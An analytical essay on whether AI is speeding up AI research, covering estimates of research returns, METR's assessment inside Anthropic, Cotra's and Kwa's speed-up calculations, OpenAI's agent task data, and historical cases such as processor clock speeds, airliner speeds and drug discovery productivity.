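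The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. Forethought divided a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, although most of those programmers were not trying to invent better algorithms.

For language models, Forethought cites only a preliminary Epoch analysis, which puts r at least as high as in image recognition. It then allows for post-training gains and new capabilities, each of which might double r, and arrives at a best guess of 1 to 4. The two doublings are judgement calls, so there is much less evidence for the top of that range than for the bottom.

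A forecaster can also estimate r from the laboratories' growth rates, by dividing the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth by the logarithm of yearly growth in staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of efficiency growth that run from 1.5× a year, for pretraining at small scale, to 10× for all gains combined. Total staff at frontier laboratories grew 2× to 3× a year from 2023 to 2025, and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3× a year. The slowest efficiency growth and the growth in chips give an r of 0.3, while the fastest efficiency growth and a yearly doubling of staff give 3.3. Data from one industry in one period can therefore yield an r that fits almost any view of what happens after automation.

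### People or experiments?

Staff and compute grew together, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which of them led to better algorithms. The answer matters because AI could multiply research labour much faster than anyone could build chips.

Suppose that each year efficiency triples, staff doubles and experimental compute grows 3.3×. The table varies labour's weight in research effort, and compute has the remaining weight. The third column is r when all inputs grow together. The fourth is the return to extra labour when compute is fixed, which is r multiplied by labour's weight. The last column assumes that AI has taken over the research, that the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, and that λ in the ideas production function is 1.

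| Labour's weight | Growth in research effort | r, all inputs | r, labour only | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0× | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4 months |
| 67% | 2.4× | 1.3 | 0.85 | 15 months |
| 50% | 2.6× | 1.2 | 0.58 | 3.3 years |
| 33% | 2.8× | 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 years |

Every row fits the assumed history exactly. Progress accelerates by itself in the first row and slows down in the other three.

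Some evidence supports the lower rows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and another that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with most of the rest going to experiments. But spending shares measure an input's importance only if laboratories divide their budgets well, and only when the mix of inputs is close to today's, so they are a poor guide to a world with a thousand times as much research labour.

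The last two columns also assume that better algorithms don't reduce the compute a useful experiment needs. If that compute falls as fast as efficiency rises, the third column applies and progress accelerates in every row, though by a thin margin. If staff had tripled every year instead of doubling, r would be between 0.9 and 1.0 in every row. Whether useful experiments stay small as models grow may therefore matter as much as how hard ideas are to find.

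### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam argued in September 2026 that AI's self-improvement will reach diminishing returns before it can become a runaway process. He accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes the argument that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process and that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last. On this view, sustaining progress takes exponentially more compute and money, and there is no sign yet that progress has accelerated. In a follow-up, Naam argued that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. An older review of many studies, cited by Erdil and colleagues, gives this some support. It found fairly strong diminishing returns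 to adding research effort in parallel.

The claim about acceleration is the weakest part of the argument. Epoch AI found that three of its four capability measures had sped up. According to Smith, even Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, economists who also doubt that an explosion is likely, accept that AI progress has accelerated. They object that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the one before.

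Laboratories may need better AI just to maintain the pace of progress. Suppose research effort has to triple every year to keep efficiency growing steadily, but a laboratory can expand its staff and compute only enough to double it. AI then has to make that effort 1.5 times as productive every year to make up the difference. Researchers could therefore report large gains from AI while the capability trend stayed straight.

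Naam's main estimate is that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues. But they estimate a return of 9% per index point against a threshold of 15%, so their loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

The size of the speed-up could account for the difference. If the model's other values stay the same, Naam's figure implies that 16 points of progress made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Even half the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would put the loop closer to sustaining itself than Naam thinks. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. METR can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam writes that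 forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

### Does the curve depend on the axes?

Equitable Growth's objection to the chip data also applies to AI. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's model had a time horizon of one hour at the end of year 1, and that horizon then grew tenfold each year.

| | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $300m | $900m |
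| Gain on the capability index | 10 points | 10 points |
| Cost per point | $30m | $90m |
| Time horizon at year's end | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| Cost per extra hour of horizon | $33m | $10m |

The research needed for each unit of progress triples on one scale and falls by 70% on the other, so the claim that "Every unit of progress costs more" depends partly on the choice of unit. Erdil and colleagues recommend choosing a scale on which exponentially growing inputs eventually produce exponential growth in output, and warn that it may not be obvious whether to use a measure, its logarithm or its exponential. Following this recommendation makes r easier to calculate, but it can't show that one scale tracks what people care about better than another.

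The strength of the feedback loop depends on the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient, so it doesn't change with the scale used to measure capability. If the capability index had twice as many points, the same improvement in algorithms would add twice as many points, but each point would raise research productivity by half as much. The result would also be the same if time horizons replaced the index. The objection that the scale is arbitrary therefore doesn't affect Naam's claim that the loop is too weak, though it greatly weakens his argument that progress is getting harder.

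His remaining difficulty is that the loop's strength may change. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whose argument Smith reports, compares AI research to mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects a similar jump in AI research because its answers can also be checked. But checking a formal proof takes little compute, whereas checking an idea about training may take a large experiment. If so, AI researchers could become very good at proposing ideas and still have to wait for the results.

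### Before and after automation

Research productivity in the chip industry was already falling in the 1970s, but a prediction that this would end Moore's law would have been wrong for decades. The industry needed only 7% more research effort each year and could keep adding it. AI laboratories have been expanding much faster, and they can't do so for long. A laboratory with 5,000 employees that doubled every year would have 160,000 after five years. Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do AI software research of any kind.

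Even a hiring slowdown would have a small effect on the date at first. In the table row that gives labour and compute equal weight, cutting staff growth from 2× to 1.2× a year while compute keeps growing at its old rate would eventually lower efficiency growth from 3× to about 2.2× a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, this would delay a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute by about four months. A fall in output per researcher while staff and compute keep growing is even less reason to forecast a later date.

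Once AI does the research, the same uncertainty about returns means that a 1,000-fold gain could take anywhere from four months to ten years. Four months would leave hardly any time to test one generation of systems before the next arrived. A forecast of the danger therefore needs a wide range for r, even when the forecast date of automation is fairly precise. Laboratories could narrow that range by publishing how many of their staff are researchers, how much they spend on experiments, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. Cunningham and colleagues have asked them for all three.

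## Evidence from inside the laboratories

A few companies hold most of the data that could show whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Some of this data became public in the autumn of 2026, when METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside and OpenAI published figures on how often AI agents finish its researchers' tasks. Evidence from inside the companies covers models that nobody else has seen, and it can suggest why progress changed pace, which a trend line can't. But the companies choose what to share, and they run their research to build models, without a control group.

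### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their assessment a week later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

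The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the data also included the date when most employees could start using each model. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor before the public knows the model exists. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Midway through the work, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

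Outsiders can't retrace most of METR's reasoning, so its conclusions are best treated as the judgement of well-informed people. None of this suggests that the conclusions are wrong.

### Did progress double?

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or three times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks.

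The published part of the case uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes, describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. The test for acceleration fits one line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

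| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1× to 2.9× is a better guide because it shows how the estimate changes when METR varies its assumptions about the test, such as how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

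According to Bot Mutiny, the 1.4× figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later pace look fast by comparison. That slow stretch fits nostalgebraist's finding that Anthropic's public scores sped up well after OpenAI's did. A forecast for the whole industry should therefore start closer to 1.4× than to 1.9×.

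The unreleased models strengthen the case that the change has lasted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by the old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) He thinks adding the newest internal models rules this out, and it raises the estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

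An earlier essay, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, suggested that Mythos Preview might have used more compute than the trend predicts, in which case the jump could be temporary. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. gw attributes OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining to a backlog of chips and ordinary human research, but outsiders can't check whether growth in training compute explains it.

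In the earlier example, a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute was 2.5 years away on the historical trend. It would be 1.3 years away if progress ran at 1.9 times that pace, 1.8 years away at 1.4 times, and 2.3 years away at 1.1 times. Forecasts that extrapolate from the faster public trends of 2026 already include much of this gain, so adding it again would double-count it.

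### Hiring or AI?

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If so, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old one, or about 1.3 times if the total speedup is 1.4 times. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about what caused the faster pace. In Brinsa's account, one researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so people left some experiments undone, and that with AI they now test far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A company can't add staff as fast as it can copy an AI system, so if hiring was the main cause, the faster pace would be harder to sustain.

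METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". For now, the acceleration comes mostly from people working with AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, concludes from the assessment that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Sceptics would want to see the redacted details, because many arguments against a software-driven explosion are about bottlenecks.

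Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 may matter for a safety policy, but it is far smaller than the measurement error, so it matters little for a forecast.

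The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A forecaster who shared that expectation has good reason to expect transformative AI sooner than they did before.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has sped up the researchers about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

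Her calculation starts from effective compute. Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so algorithmic efficiency had to supply all of the extra progress. Let s be efficiency's share of growth before the acceleration. To double the total, efficiency must grow faster by a factor of:

1 + 1/s

Efficiency now has to grow three times as fast if it used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra first estimates this factor at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. With the growth rates used earlier, fivefold a year for compute and threefold for efficiency, efficiency's share s is about 0.4 and the factor is 3.5.

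This step assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Ho and colleagues' formula has that form, but if the same increase in that logarithm adds more points at the top of the scale, AECI could rise twice as fast without effective compute growing twice as fast.

From efficiency she moves to labour. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra chips for experiments, doubling the output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The result depends heavily on labour's weight:

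| Labour's weight in research | Labour needed for 2× the output | For 3× the output |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2.8× | 5.2× |
| 55% (Greenblatt's estimate) | 3.5× | 7.4× |
| Half (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
| One third | 8× | 27× |

If Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute for experiments than the old trend implied, they needed less help from AI. METR's published statement about compute is about training, so it doesn't show whether that happened.

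Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times to account for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when progress is faster. She stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

The ideas production function shows how sensitive this last step is. Suppose that r is 1 and that efficiency growth has doubled on a logarithmic scale, from threefold to ninefold a year. After six months, algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient as they would have been, and each further percentage gain takes 1.7 times the effort. Research effort must then be about 3.5 times what it would have been, and labour about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But if growth has tripled on that scale, labour must be 81 times what it would have been after six months, which is hard to believe.

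So either the upper part of her range is wrong, or AI has been driving the acceleration for less than six months, or r is well above 1. With r at 3, the two results fall to 6 and 19. A high r would make the present speed-up easier to explain and an explosion after full automation more likely.

Cotra's figure of ten means that every researcher works ten times as fast. This is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, because adding people in parallel has diminishing returns. She notes that her figure agrees well with reports from Anthropic's staff, who said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Those reports came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

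### What eight times as much code is worth

METR's Thomas Kwa worked in the opposite direction, inferring researchers' speedup from their output. His data point comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

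Kwa (2026) assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, the researcher's speed-up U depends on the growth in code output M and the share of time spent coding β:

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Kwa varied σ, which measures how easily code can substitute for other work, because more code may help little if researchers still have to think, read and talk to colleagues as slowly as before.

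| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The answer hardly depends on whether code can replace other work. If it can't, people will spend less time coding, so eight times the output means that coding became extremely fast and freed many hours. If it can, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same output.

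The quality of the code is a bigger problem. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, his estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI-written code also tends to be verbose. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for that lowers the range to 1.84–2.08. If half of the remaining code was also nearly useless for research, the simple formula gives only about 1.5.

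Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He also assumes that people divide their time sensibly, but they may spend too much of it coding with AI because they enjoy it.

Kwa's figure of 2.5 and Cotra's figure of ten measure the same kind of speed-up, a few months apart. Under Kwa's simplest formula, coding alone would produce a tenfold speed-up only if code output rose a hundredfold. With a smaller rise in code output, AI would also have to speed up other work, for example by multiplying code output by 25 and making other work four times as fast. Kwa thinks his estimate could be too low because AI may be helping with other work, where even a 1.3-fold gain would raise a speed-up of 2.83 to 3.22.

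Cotra's steps can also be run in reverse, starting from his figure of a 2.5-fold speed-up of labour. That speed-up multiplies research output by about 1.6. If efficiency accounted for half of past growth, overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast as before, close to METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers. The coding data therefore support a real acceleration by mid-2026 but not, by themselves, a doubling of the pace.

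Surveys leave the size of the productivity gain uncertain. In a survey by METR (2026), the median reported gain was 1.4 to 2 times in the value of respondents' work and 3 times in speed. Anthropic's engineers reported the fourfold gain mentioned earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

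Controlled experiments have given much lower numbers. In the 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. Developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI Futures cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR considered this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kwa says developers came to prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could no longer run such a trial. As the effect grows, fewer people will agree to work without AI, so good controls may be hardest to get when forecasters most need them.

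### Half of an afternoon's tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents independently completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the more complex coding for inference. This weakness matters for growth models because inference code affects how many AI researchers a laboratory can run on its chips. An AI that can't improve that code would limit how many copies of itself can run. Agents are also expensive, with the heaviest users spending up to $23,000 a day, and the chips that run them can't run experiments at the same time.

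A doubling of the success rate is of little use for measuring pace until it is converted into a time horizon. On METR's success curve, with the slope found for GPT-5, a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of a fixed length corresponds to a horizon 3.7 times longer. Over seven months, this means the horizon doubled every 3.7 months, almost the same as the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's tests. With a steeper slope of 1.2, the doubling time would be 5.6 months.

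The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide progress. Researchers may also learn which tasks suit agents, which would exaggerate it. In its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company announced an automated "research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can complete some tasks of that length and still fail more than half of those that take a skilled researcher an afternoon. The company also warns in the report that overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures of research activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

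### Naam's gap

Three days after OpenAI published its data, Naam used them to argue that forecasters had badly overestimated what AI can do in real work. He compared the horizons at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with those implied by the models' scores on the Epoch index. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier as of 1 September, the index implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

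Naam lists three pushbacks, and each deserves some weight.

The Epoch index might be the wrong measure. In METR's November tests, public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success. If their 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter, as it was for GPT-5, it is about 5 hours, not 26.7. Using this figure would shrink the gap with OpenAI from 133-fold to about 25-fold, so much of the largest gap may come from converting one measure into another.

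Public scores provide little evidence that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The best models of Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level on the Epoch index, though Anthropic's did better on Epoch's own office work. Anthropic's unreleased models might be further ahead. Naam couldn't include Anthropic because it hasn't published comparable data, and he calls that irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. He is right that OpenAI's openness makes its claims easier to test.

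Some tasks may also be impossible, for instance if the agent lacks access to a file it needs. Even a few of these can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose no one can do 11% of the tasks handed to OpenAI's agents, and the rest follow METR's curve for a model with a horizon of about three hours. The agents would then complete 46% of tasks of typical length for the two-to-four-hour group, but their 80% horizon would be only 12 minutes. Both numbers match OpenAI's. A horizon of minutes at 80% is therefore compatible with one of hours at 50%, though the match doesn't prove that 11% of the tasks were impossible.

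It could also explain why Naam found slow growth where the 50% figures suggest fast growth. If many of the remaining failures have little to do with a task's length, better models will improve the 50% horizon much more than the 80% one. Those failures still matter, whatever their cause, to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

OpenAI's agents have a time horizon of two to three hours at 50% success, about a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. That gap is smaller than the one in Naam's headline numbers but still large, and it is consistent with the finding that models do worse on messy work.

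The effect on forecast dates depends on whether the gap is growing. A constant tenfold gap delays any horizon by 3.3 doublings, or about a year at one doubling every 3.6 months. A constant 133-fold gap delays it by about two years. If real-work horizons double only every seven months, the delays are about two and four years, and they get longer for more distant milestones. Naam's estimate of the gap's size therefore justifies a forecast date for automated research one or two years later for anyone who had read METR's horizons as a measure of real work. His claim that the gap is growing would justify a much larger change, but it covers only four months at one company, and the success rates from March to October are evidence against it.

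## Past technologies that stopped improving

AI's record covers only a few years of fast growth, while other technologies have records of several decades. People who expect AI to slow down often cite three whose steep trends ended: processor clock speed, airliner speed and the discovery of new medicines. These stalled for different reasons and with different kinds of warning.

### Processor clock speed

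A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs through each second. Intel's 8088 ran at 5 MHz (5 million cycles) in 1979, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz (3.8 billion) in 2004. In October 2004 Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz chip (Gruener, *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*), ending a 25-year run in which clock speed had grown about 30% a year. The Register (2004) still expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in 2006. Almost twenty years after the cancellation, Intel (2024) announced the world's fastest desktop processor, at 6.2 GHz. At the old pace, clock speed would have reached about 650 GHz by then.

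The cause was heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out what happens when every part of a transistor shrinks together. If k is the factor by which its dimensions shrink, V the supply voltage and f the clock speed, then:

power per unit of chip area ∝ k × V² × f

When k is 2, halving the voltage and doubling the clock speed makes the right-hand side 2 × ¼ × 2 = 1. Under this pattern, called Dennard scaling, the chip has four times as many transistors in the same area, and they run twice as fast, but the chip gets no hotter.

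In practice the voltage fell too slowly. Transistors leak current even when switched off, and the leakage grows quickly as their switching voltage falls. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues) covers 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. Between the Intel 80386 of 1985 and the Pentium 4, dimensions shrank 16-fold and clock speed rose 200-fold, but voltage fell only fourfold. The formula gives a 200-fold increase in heat per unit of area. Clever design kept the actual increase to about 32-fold by 2005, but the savings from design had stopped growing by then.

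Faster processor clocks were physically possible. EDACafe (2020), drawing on an industry roadmap, reports that transistors could have run circuits at tens of GHz, but manufacturers had to choose between higher frequency and more transistors. They chose more transistors because cooling a hotter chip cost more than the extra speed was worth. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives the same economic reason.

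Transistor counts kept growing at their earlier pace. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the AMD server chip described in *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core* (Mujtaba, 2026) has 203 billion. That is a doubling every 2.1 years on average over 55 years, although AMD now spreads the transistors over several pieces of silicon. Rupp points out in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* that the additional transistors went into more cores, which are separate processors on one chip. The AMD chip has up to 256. Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) examined more than 4,000 processors and graphics chips and found that the performance of graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations in parallel, was still rising.

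In 2005, stalled clock speeds would have been the wrong basis for predicting slower AI progress. Neural networks need many simple calculations that can run in parallel, and the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition used two graphics cards.

Other software gained much less. If a tenth of a program has to run step by step, 256 cores make it only 9.7 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. According to the National Research Council, the performance of a single program improved by over 50% a year until about 2004, and more slowly after that. Whether single-program speed or transistor count is the fair measure of progress depends on what someone wants to compute. Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* discusses the resulting argument over which to use.

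### Experts who saw the wall and forecast through it

Clock speed was still rising quickly around 2000, so it gave almost no warning that it would stop improving, but heat and voltage did. Dennard's 1974 paper already mentioned the leakage problem. In 2000, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues warned in *Clock Rate versus IPC* that gains in clock speed were diminishing.

In February 2001, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, warned that without a change in design, chips would be as hot as a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and as hot as the sun's surface five years later, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor'chips* (2001). Yet in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) also predicted that a processor in 2010 would run at 20 to 30 GHz.

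| Forecast | Clock speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intel in 1989, for 2000 | Over 250 MHz | 1,500 MHz |
| Gelsinger in 2001, for 2010 | 20–30 GHz | 6.2 GHz by 2024 |
| Industry roadmap of 2001, for 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 6.2 GHz by 2024 |
| Industry roadmap of 2001, for 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 6.2 GHz by 2024 |

The roadmap figures, which Kahng (2002) reproduces, came from the chip industry's joint planning document. Gelsinger cited the first row as a reason to forecast boldly, because Intel had underestimated progress in 1989. He predicted a billion transistors per chip by 2010, and chips passed that number. But on clock speed, correcting for the earlier underestimate produced a larger overestimate. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI could overcorrect in the same way.

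*Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a write-up of an unfinished research project, found that the roadmaps cut their clock-speed projections sharply only in 2007, three years after Intel's cancellation. The new projections started at 4.7 GHz and rose about 8% a year, which was still too optimistic. The roadmaps described their numbers as targets, and a company can sensibly set a target it doesn't expect to reach, but readers didn't always treat the numbers that way. The source note for Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* lists roadmap projections as the data for 2001 to 2016, so much of the chart's exponential line was a forecast.

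### Airliners

The DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 200 miles an hour. The Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at 550 to 600. Another increase of the same proportion would have put airliners above 1,600 by 1980, but the Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, cruises at about 560.

Drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, about 660 miles an hour at cruising height. Engineers knew this before the jet age. Concorde carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land. Congress had stopped funding an American competitor in 1971. Cost, noise and politics limited airliner speeds as well as physics, and too few passengers would pay to save a few hours.

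Airlines chose planes that cost less per seat to fly over faster ones. New airliners of the mid-2010s burned a little over half as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as those of the late 1960s. As with processors, the industry kept improving something customers valued more. But cheaper seats didn't shorten flights, whereas parallel chips could do much of the work that people had wanted faster clocks for.

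The plateau in airliner speeds was not foreseeable from the trend in past speeds. Boeing put the 747's cockpit above the main deck partly so that the nose could open for cargo, because it expected supersonic aircraft to take over passenger travel. An estimate of the fuel cost of each extra mile per hour would have been a better guide than the trend.

### New medicines per dollar

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new medicines that American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, a total fall of around 80-fold. In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues named the pattern Eroom's law, a reference to Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

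Drug approvals per year stayed roughly level over much of this period because spending grew by about 8% a year. Chip companies had expanded their research effort by about 7% a year and got exponential improvement. Part of this contrast comes from the units, since approving a steady number of new drugs each year is more like adding a steady number of transistors than like steadily doubling their number. But no other measure of the drug industry's output grew the way transistor counts did.

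The research tools improved greatly. In Farmer and Lafond's data (*How predictable is technological progress?*, 2015), the cost of DNA sequencing fell by an average of 57% a year, but cheaper sequencing couldn't shorten a clinical trial. Scannell's group also blamed, among other things, stricter regulators and the growing stock of cheap older drugs that any new one has to beat. A medicine that would have been a breakthrough in 1960 may have no market today, so demand was part of the problem.

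Drug research had the longest warning in the data, with a decline in productivity visible on a logarithmic chart for decades. But the decline stopped around 2010 and productivity partly recovered, so someone who extrapolated the slowdown would also have been wrong.

The drug case is most relevant to what happens after an AI capability exists. Software can improve quickly while trials, approvals or physical experiments hold up the final result. This could delay transformative AI without delaying the automation of AI research.

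### Ends that didn't arrive

The roadmaps that failed to predict the end of rising clock speeds also predicted an end to transistor scaling that didn't happen. In 1999 the industry warned of a "Red Brick Wall", a set of problems with no known solution that could block further scaling by 2005. The 2001 edition moved the date to 2003. One of the problems was that an insulating layer had become so thin that electrons leaked through it. Engineers had been working on thicker layers of other materials since the mid-1990s, with unpredictable results, and in 2007 Intel began selling chips that used them.

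Both warnings were about leaking electrons. Specialists had understood both problems for years but couldn't tell in advance which one had an affordable solution. When the project's author asked Dennard about the failed forecasts, he replied that betting against Moore's law "was often a losing game".

Solar cells have a similar history. In 2013 dollars, one watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 ($256 at the time) and $0.82 in 2013, a 2,330-fold fall. The price stopped falling for several years in the 2000s, when purified silicon was scarce, and then fell faster than before. The International Energy Agency's main scenarios repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off, but actual installations kept growing.

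### How well do trends predict?

Individual histories can support almost any expectation. Farmer and Lafond instead tested one simple forecasting rule on many technologies. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Starting from past dates in each record, they estimated a trend from the previous five yearly changes and extended it by up to 20 years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

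They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by the average trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The expected squared error, measured in units of the yearly shocks' variance, is:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here m is the number of past yearly changes and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend. With five years of data and a five-year forecast, the formula gives 20, so a typical error is about 4.5 times the size of a yearly shock.

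Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, averaging about three quarters of the yearly trend, so forecast error can be expressed in years of progress. A five-year forecast from five years of data would typically be off by about 3.4 years of progress. Actual squared errors were roughly double what the formula gives because good and bad years each tend to come in runs, which raises the typical error to nearly five years. With 16 years of data, it would be two to three years.

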